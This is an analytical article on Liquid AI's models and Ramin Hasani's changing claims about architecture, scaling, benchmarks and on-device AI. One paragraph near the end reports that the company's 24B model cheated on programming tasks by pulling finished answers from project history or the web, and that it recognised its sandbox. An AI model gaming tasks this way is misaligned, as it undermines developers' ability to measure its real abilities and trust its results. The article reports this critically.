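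A model that saves memory by compressing what it has read may lose details that a transformer would have kept. To address this, Liquid AI reported scores on RULER, a test of how well models find and use information in long texts. LFM-3B, which has 3.1 billion parameters, scored 89.5 at 32,000 tokens. Microsoft's somewhat larger Phi-3.5 scored 87.3, and Meta's Llama 3.2, about the same size as LFM-3B, scored 74.1. This is the best result in the release, and it suggests that the compression did little harm at that length. The company gave no score for longer texts, where compression would save the most memory. Its later models brought back some attention, mixed with convolutional layers, as *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* describes.

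### Did the first models outperform transformers?

Hasani told Digital Disruption that liquid models "consistently outperform transformers", just after describing a DNA model with fewer than a billion parameters. He said it made fewer errors than a comparable GPT and could design sequences for proteins whose shapes match natural ones. These proteins still had to be tested as possible drugs. For language, Liquid AI had published its own comparisons. The table compares each of the first three LFMs with one transformer of broadly similar size; scores are percentages.

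| Benchmark | LFM-1B | Llama 3.2 (1.2B) | LFM-3B | Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | LFM-40B | Gemma 2 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 58.6 | 45.5 | 66.2 | 68.9 | 78.8 | 76.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 30.7 | 19.4 | 38.4 | 38.3 | 55.6 | 45.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 67.3 | 59.7 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 85.8 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 55.0 | 41.3 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 67.2 | 74.8 |
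| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.3 | 33.4 | 70.3 | 79.2 | 76.0 | 84.5 |

The smallest model beat Llama on all five tests, and HellaSwag was the only test on which any model in its class beat it. LFM-3B, which is 18% smaller than Phi-3.5, lost to it on four of the five, two of them narrowly. LFM-40B lost to Google's Gemma 2 on three. It has more parameters than Gemma 2 but uses only 12 billion of them for each token, so it needs more storage and less computation. The models were competitive, but by the company's own figures they did not consistently outperform transformers.

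Independent scores for LFM-40B were lower. Opper's *LFM 40B* lists 43% on MMLU-Pro, compared with the 55.6% Liquid AI reported, although differences in how the testers asked the questions may explain part of the gap. It also lists 10% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, which is consistent with Liquid AI's warning that the models were not good at writing code without examples. In NC-Bench's *Liquid*, a small set of tests, the model scored 80% in mathematics but 23% in following rules. Hasani named instruction-following as one of the company's strengths a few months later, possibly with newer models in mind.

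Readers can't tell even from the good scores how much the architecture contributed, because the competing models came from different companies, with different training data, and Liquid AI attributed its results partly to its data and training methods. Hasani acknowledged that nobody could simply swap a transformer for a liquid network and expect a far better system, and said his company had also had to build its software infrastructure from scratch. To isolate the effect of the architecture, researchers would have to train a transformer and a liquid model on the same data with the same amount of computing.

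The company's claim about scaling has a similar weakness. Liquid AI (2024) announced "a new scaling law for generative AI". A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as its size, data or computing grows. Researchers obtain one by training a series of models that are otherwise as similar as possible. Three models are very few for this, especially because the largest has a different design from the other two.

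In the Digital Disruption interview, Hasani was more careful about scale. His team had trained models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, and the results looked promising, but he said "we have to see how much we can push the boundaries". A funding round led by the chipmaker AMD was meant to pay for the attempt. When the host asked whether liquid models might replace everything else, he said there was "that potential" if they worked at a larger scale. He also said that no single model would dominate, and praised Claude for coding and GPT for general questions. He called transformers "brilliant" because their design builds in few assumptions and relies on an operation simple enough to scale. He argued against them only tentatively, saying that "maybe" the operators his team had taken from nature were necessary for AI that people could control and rely on.

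## How his account changed, mid-2025 to 2026: scale, attention and AI on personal devices

In early 2025 Hasani still thought liquid models might replace transformers if they worked at a larger scale. By July 2026, when he spoke to The Cognitive Revolution, he expected transformers to keep winning at the largest sizes. He now said the most important use of architecture research was making models efficient, and his company was building small models for phones, laptops and cars.

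The shift had begun a year earlier. When Liquid AI (2025) released LFM2 in July 2025, Hasani said the models were meant for "on-device deployment on any processor". In September, SiliconANGLE (2025) covered the company's "Nanos", specialised models with 350 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and quoted his slogan for them, "we ship intelligence to the device". In October, in theCUBE's *Ramin Hasani, Liquid AI* (2025), he predicted that data centres would run the most sophisticated AI, such as AI scientists, while devices would handle private or urgent tasks. He expressed the same view in McKinsey's undated interview *The case for liquid foundation models*, saying that the world does need the data centres now being built.

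### "Scaling laws define architecture"

"I believe scaling laws define architecture," Hasani told The Cognitive Revolution, meaning that the best design for a model depends on its size. Every architecture has built-in assumptions, which he calls biases. A convolution, for example, combines each token with its near neighbours, on the assumption that they matter most. This helps a small model by leaving it less to learn. A very large model can learn from its data which tokens matter, and the assumption hurts its performance when the relevant word is 10,000 words back. Attention assumes very little about which tokens belong together, so Hasani expects it to work best at trillions of parameters. He thought other designs could do better up to about 100 billion parameters, or perhaps a trillion.

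Liquid AI trained models of between 10 million and 72 billion parameters to see how different designs scaled, so his evidence covers only part of that range, and what he says about trillions is an extrapolation. It fits what other companies build, though. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, said in his introduction to the episode that attention-based models still generalize better than any known alternative and dominate the frontier.

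Hasani's own examples suggest that the choice of architecture depends not only on model size but also on the length of the input, the amount of data and the kind of problem. DNA has only four letters, but a human genome is about three billion letters long. Comparing every pair would take more than four billion billion comparisons in each attention layer, which is infeasible for a model of any size. He also said that recurrent networks remain very strong on audio when data is scarce, and that models based on differential equations suit physical simulations.

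This is still a large concession, because he had long presented attention's quadratic cost as the transformer's great weakness. He now said that "maybe we really need N to the power two" to reach the highest performance.

### Why liquid networks stayed small

Labenz asked why nobody had built a liquid network with billions of neurons. Hasani answered that the neurons are nonlinear, and that nonlinear recurrent networks are hard to run in parallel. Nonlinear updates don't combine as neatly as linear ones. Under the rule new x = x² + u, two steps give (x² + u₁)² + u₂, which contains x to the fourth power. After ten steps the formula contains x to the power of 1,024, so it is far easier to work through the steps one at a time. The CfC's rule is different but also nonlinear, so the CfC has to take its inputs one at a time even though it doesn't need a solver.

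Hasani gave two different figures for how large these networks can get. Early in the interview he said that the closed-form solution meant "now I can have billions of neurons next to each other". When Labenz asked how far the original design had scaled, he said hundreds of thousands, "maybe 1,000,000 to 10 million neurons". The first figure makes sense only as a theoretical limit. Even the second may be too high, since he put the file size of such networks at 1 to 25 megabytes. By his rule of seven parameters per neuron, and assuming four bytes per parameter, a 25-megabyte file holds about 900,000 neurons. The smallest model in the company's LFM2.5 family has 230 million parameters, over 30 times as many as would fit in that file.

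The closed-form paper did not lead to giant liquid networks. Hasani said that researchers, including his own, are looking for faster ways to run nonlinear networks in sequence. For now he recommends the original liquid networks for jobs such as predicting sensor readings, simulating a chemical reaction in a factory, or making decisions within microseconds. A Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, can run them.

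He said liquid networks are adaptive but aren't continual learners, because their parameters stay fixed. In his example of rain on a car's camera, the network adapts by applying a low-pass filter, which smooths out rapid changes. A simple low-pass filter is new x = 0.9x + 0.1u. If a raindrop changes the input u from 0 to 1 for a single frame, x rises only to 0.1 and then fades. If the change lasts, x reaches 0.65 after ten frames. A liquid network can also adjust the 0.9 to suit the input. But a filter that smooths out raindrops will also delay the response to a child running into the road, so the network must already have learned which changes to smooth, since its equation doesn't supply that knowledge.

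Hasani had made the same distinction to theCUBE in October 2025. But later in the interview, he described a future in which chips let a model train on incoming data while it runs, which would be continual learning. He presented it as something for hardware and software companies to develop together.

### Letting a search choose the design

With liquid networks ruled out for language, Liquid AI needed another architecture. Hasani said that at most AI companies, a few star researchers, whom he called "the Avengers of the architectures", choose the architecture from personal experience. Liquid AI had hired inventors of several rival designs. It made the choice with an automated search, which he described to theCUBE as "an AI that designs AI".

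The search works by evolution. It assembles candidate models from a set of 50 to 100 building blocks, including kinds of attention, convolution and recurrence. It measures each candidate's speed, latency and memory use on real hardware, and its quality on about 100 tasks. It then keeps the best candidates, varies them and repeats the process. Hasani stressed that the team doesn't judge quality by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts the next token, because a model's perplexity can improve without the model getting better at the tasks customers care about.

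The search for LFM2 produced a design in which 70 to 80% of the layers, by Hasani's figures, use a simple block called the double-gated short convolution, and the rest use attention. If each token is a single number, and the last three tokens are 2, 4 and 6, a convolution with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 gives the weighted sum 0.4 + 1.2 + 3 = 4.6. The gates are multipliers that the layer calculates from its input. If the first gate sets the middle token to zero, the sum falls to 3.4, and if the second gate then halves the sum, the layer outputs 1.7. The result for each token doesn't depend on the results for earlier tokens, so a computer can process the whole text at once during training.

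Hasani said the search removed "all the human biases", including his own. It did reject much of what his field had been building, such as the more elaborate state-space models, which makes the resulting design more credible than one chosen by its inventors. But people still decided which blocks to include and which tasks to count. The search also covered less hardware than he suggested. He spoke of testing on processors from AMD, Qualcomm, Intel and ARM, but Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) states that the search for LFM2 used the processors of one phone and one laptop. For LFM3, released in October 2026, the company widened the search to 14 combinations of device and software.

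The wider search led to more attention. LFM3's text model has 1.7 billion parameters in 24 layers:

| Kind of layer | Layers | Tokens each position can use | Pairs compared per layer at 262,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated short convolution | 13 | 7 | none |
| Sliding-window attention | 5 | 256 | 67 million |
| Global attention | 6 | all earlier ones | 34 billion |

The last column is for the longest text the model accepts, 262,144 tokens. Global attention compares each token with itself and every token before it, which makes 262,144 × 262,145 / 2 pairs, or about 34 billion. With a window of 256 tokens, the count is roughly 262,144 × 256, or 67 million, about 500 times fewer. The six global layers still make 206 billion comparisons, against 825 billion if all 24 layers were global. Mixing the two kinds of layer therefore cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of about four, but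 that number still roughly quadruples when a long text doubles in length. Hasani's early 2025 claim that computation in liquid models grows linearly with text length doesn't apply to LFM3.

The global layers are there because the other layers have a limited range. Each convolution reaches back at most 6 tokens and each sliding window at most 255, so all 18 of those layers together reach back about 1,350 tokens. If a contract names a party on page 1 and refers to it on page 200, only global attention can connect the two.

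LFM3 also doesn't fit well with the idea that scale defines architecture. It has 35% fewer parameters than the LFM2.5 model it replaces, so by Hasani's rule it should need more built-in structure. Instead, the share of layers using some kind of attention rose from 20 or 30% to about 46% (11 of 24). The company says it redesigned the model for agents, which work with long texts and many tools, so the task seems to have mattered more than the size.

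### What is still liquid

When asked about gating, Hasani said, "That's a liquid structure", and called input dependence one of his team's fundamental discoveries. He added that "all the magic happens in the backward pass", meaning during training. If a layer's output is g·w·u, where u is the input, w a weight and g the gate, a small change in w changes the output in proportion to g·u. Training on an example for which g is close to zero therefore hardly changes w, so the network learns when to use a connection as well as how strong to make it.

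Input dependence links the worm-inspired networks to LFM3, but only weakly. In an LTC, the input changes the time constant, which determines how long the neuron retains past input. In LFM3's convolutions, the input can weaken or strengthen what the layer receives from the last seven tokens, but it can't extend the layer's memory beyond them. LFM3 doesn't use the LTC's differential equation, time constant or recurrence. Input dependence also isn't unique to liquid models. LSTMs have had input-dependent gates since the 1990s, and Hasani himself said that attention is naturally input-dependent, in a less structured form.

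He also claimed that his team brought input dependence to state-space models with Liquid-S4, a year and a half before Mamba made it popular. Liquid-S4 did come first, in September 2022, but Mamba followed about 14 months later, in December 2023. Liquid-S4 adds a term in which the input multiplies the state, as in the LTC equation, while Mamba recalculates its step size and other coefficients from each token and has a fast way to run the resulting computation on graphics chips. Liquid-S4's earlier date doesn't show that Mamba's inventors got the idea from it.

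### Privacy, ownership and energy

Hasani's argument for trusting liquid models also changed. He doesn't mention white-box AI, interpretability or the risk of catastrophe in the Cognitive Revolution interview. He does mention recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, but as a way to correct the bad habits of human designers. Labenz had asked him to concentrate on technical details, so the omission may partly reflect the questions. But he doesn't bring up interpretability with theCUBE or McKinsey either. He told McKinsey that his company's methods give businesses "a lot more control, certainty, and reliability", but didn't repeat the earlier claim that developers could trace each mistake to its cause.

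Hasani now offers control over where a model runs and who holds the data. In a second interview with theCUBE, in late 2025, he said that a service running entirely on the customer's device avoids many regulatory hurdles because the data never leaves it. He told McKinsey that a car can't depend on the cloud for a critical safety feature, since the connection may drop. These are good arguments, and they are easier to check than the white-box claim because anyone can disconnect a phone and see whether the model still works. But they apply equally to a small transformer. They also concern a different kind of trust, since a model that runs privately and doesn't need a connection can still give a wrong answer.

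Privacy becomes harder to guarantee once devices and data centres share the work. Liquid Context, software that the company adapted for Qualcomm's phone chips in September 2026, learns a user's routines and preferences from signals on the device. The company says this personal context stays on the device (Constantin, 2026, *Liquid AI puts a personal context layer for agents on Snapdragon*). But the software passes relevant parts to the agents a user chooses, and some of those may run in the cloud. In the July interview, Hasani said small models could remove identifying information before anything leaves the device. That would help, though a message without a name may still contain a diagnosis, a school and the time of an appointment.

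His argument about energy is also basically sound. He said that people shouldn't use the most powerful model to extract a few facts from a document, and that there isn't enough energy to run everything in data centres. In AMD's *Rethinking AI from Silicon to Systems* (2026), he pointed to neural processing units, chips that can run AI continuously at very low power. He sometimes overstates the problem. He told theCUBE that the energy use of large language models rises "exponentially" with the data they process, but the computation for attention grows quadratically, which is much slower. The total saving also depends on how people use small models. Liquid AI advertises that dozens of LFM3 agents can run in the background all day because "tokens are free", and some of that would be extra work that nobody would have paid a data centre to do.

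### How capable the small models are

Hasani told theCUBE that a model with 300 million parameters can match GPT-5 on specialised tasks, and told McKinsey that his models do so at up to a thousandth of the size of frontier models. Liquid AI's own results for LFM3 show that the restriction to specialised tasks matters a great deal. The table compares LFM3 with two larger models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

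| Test | LFM3 (1.7B) | Qwen3.5 (4.7B) | Qwen3.5 (9.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (tasks in business software) | 41.3 | 8.7 | 15.1 |
| WebArena-Verified (tasks in a browser) | 38.4 | 21.9 | 28.9 |
| BFCL V4 (calling software tools) | 71.4 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 43.4 | 41.2 | 51.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 63.4 | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| RULER (finding information in 128,000 tokens) | 65.6 | 84.6 | 87.1 |

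LFM3 beats a model more than five times its size at operating software, the main task of an agent on a phone. It is well behind on science, and Liquid AI accepts that larger models are still better on knowledge and agentic coding. The RULER score is more awkward, because long texts were supposed to be the strength of the liquid approach, but it is far better than the 1.2 that the company's previous 2.6-billion-parameter model scored.

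Another of the company's tests, AA-Omniscience, is relevant to Hasani's old claim that liquid models would hallucinate less. It consists of hard factual questions that the model can decline to answer. By the published rates, LFM3 gets about 7 of every 100 questions right, gets 7 wrong and declines the other 86. The larger Qwen model gets 13 right but 41 wrong. LFM3's tendency to decline is valuable on a device that can look things up. It probably comes from training, though, because the company's previous model was just as liquid and got about 42 wrong.

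Liquid AI reported in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) that small reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, are especially prone to repeating a phrase until they reach their output limit. When a model is uncertain, it falls back on a common word such as "Wait", and each repetition makes the next more likely. An early version of LFM2.5-2.6B did this in 10.2% of its answers to hard mathematics and programming problems. The team found the token at which each loop began and trained the model to prefer other tokens at that point, which reduced the rate to 1.4%. But an agent may take many steps, and if each of ten steps were as hard as those problems, the chance of at least one loop would still be about 13%.

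Liquid AI met a more worrying problem while training its largest model of 2026, which has 24 billion parameters. According to *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026), the model learned to cheat on programming tasks by looking for the finished answer in a project's history or on public websites. It also identified its environment as a sandbox, a closed system for testing. The company suspected that the training data contained similar behaviour, and it tightened the sandboxes. A developer would deal with cheating or loops in a transformer the same way. Neither of the company's accounts of these problems uses the control theory that was supposed to let engineers trace a liquid model's mistakes.

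Labenz found that a one-billion-parameter Liquid model runs fast enough on an iPhone for basic jobs, such as sorting private documents, though it is "admittedly far from the frontier". When he asked how to put one in charge of his own files and messages, Hasani replied, "None of the local models today are there." A user would first have to fine-tune the model, which would cost between tens of dollars and a few thousand. Hasani's case for small models is strongest for limited, repetitive jobs in which speed matters, and his commercial examples are of this kind. He said that Shopify, the online shopping platform, already uses his company's models in production, and that one project completes a search in 20 milliseconds. He also described a contract with Mercedes-Benz for a 600-megabyte voice model that runs inside the car.

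### New learning algorithms

Hasani doesn't expect better architecture alone to bring humanlike intelligence to a phone. He noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts and said current algorithms would not come close to its intelligence per watt. He explains the gap in terms of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Given the pairs 1→3, 2→5 and 3→7, a model may infer that 4 goes to 9. Hasani believes models have learned a rough version of a single method, least squares, which finds the line that best fits the examples. People can also learn by trial and error, run simulations in their heads and weigh probabilities.

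He thinks these abilities have to emerge from the right training objective, as in-context learning emerged from predicting the next token. He considers adding reinforcement learning (training by reward) afterwards the wrong way to get them, though his own company relies on it to train its agents. He didn't say what the new objectives should be. Least squares also describes how models handle number puzzles like this one better than it describes how they follow an example written in prose.

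Hasani nevertheless described himself as a techno-optimist to both The Cognitive Revolution and McKinsey, and told McKinsey that AI could help to "cure cancer once and for all". At the end of the July interview, he said that AI agents now allow almost anyone to do frontier research, and that he wanted people to approach the technology with curiosity instead of fear.
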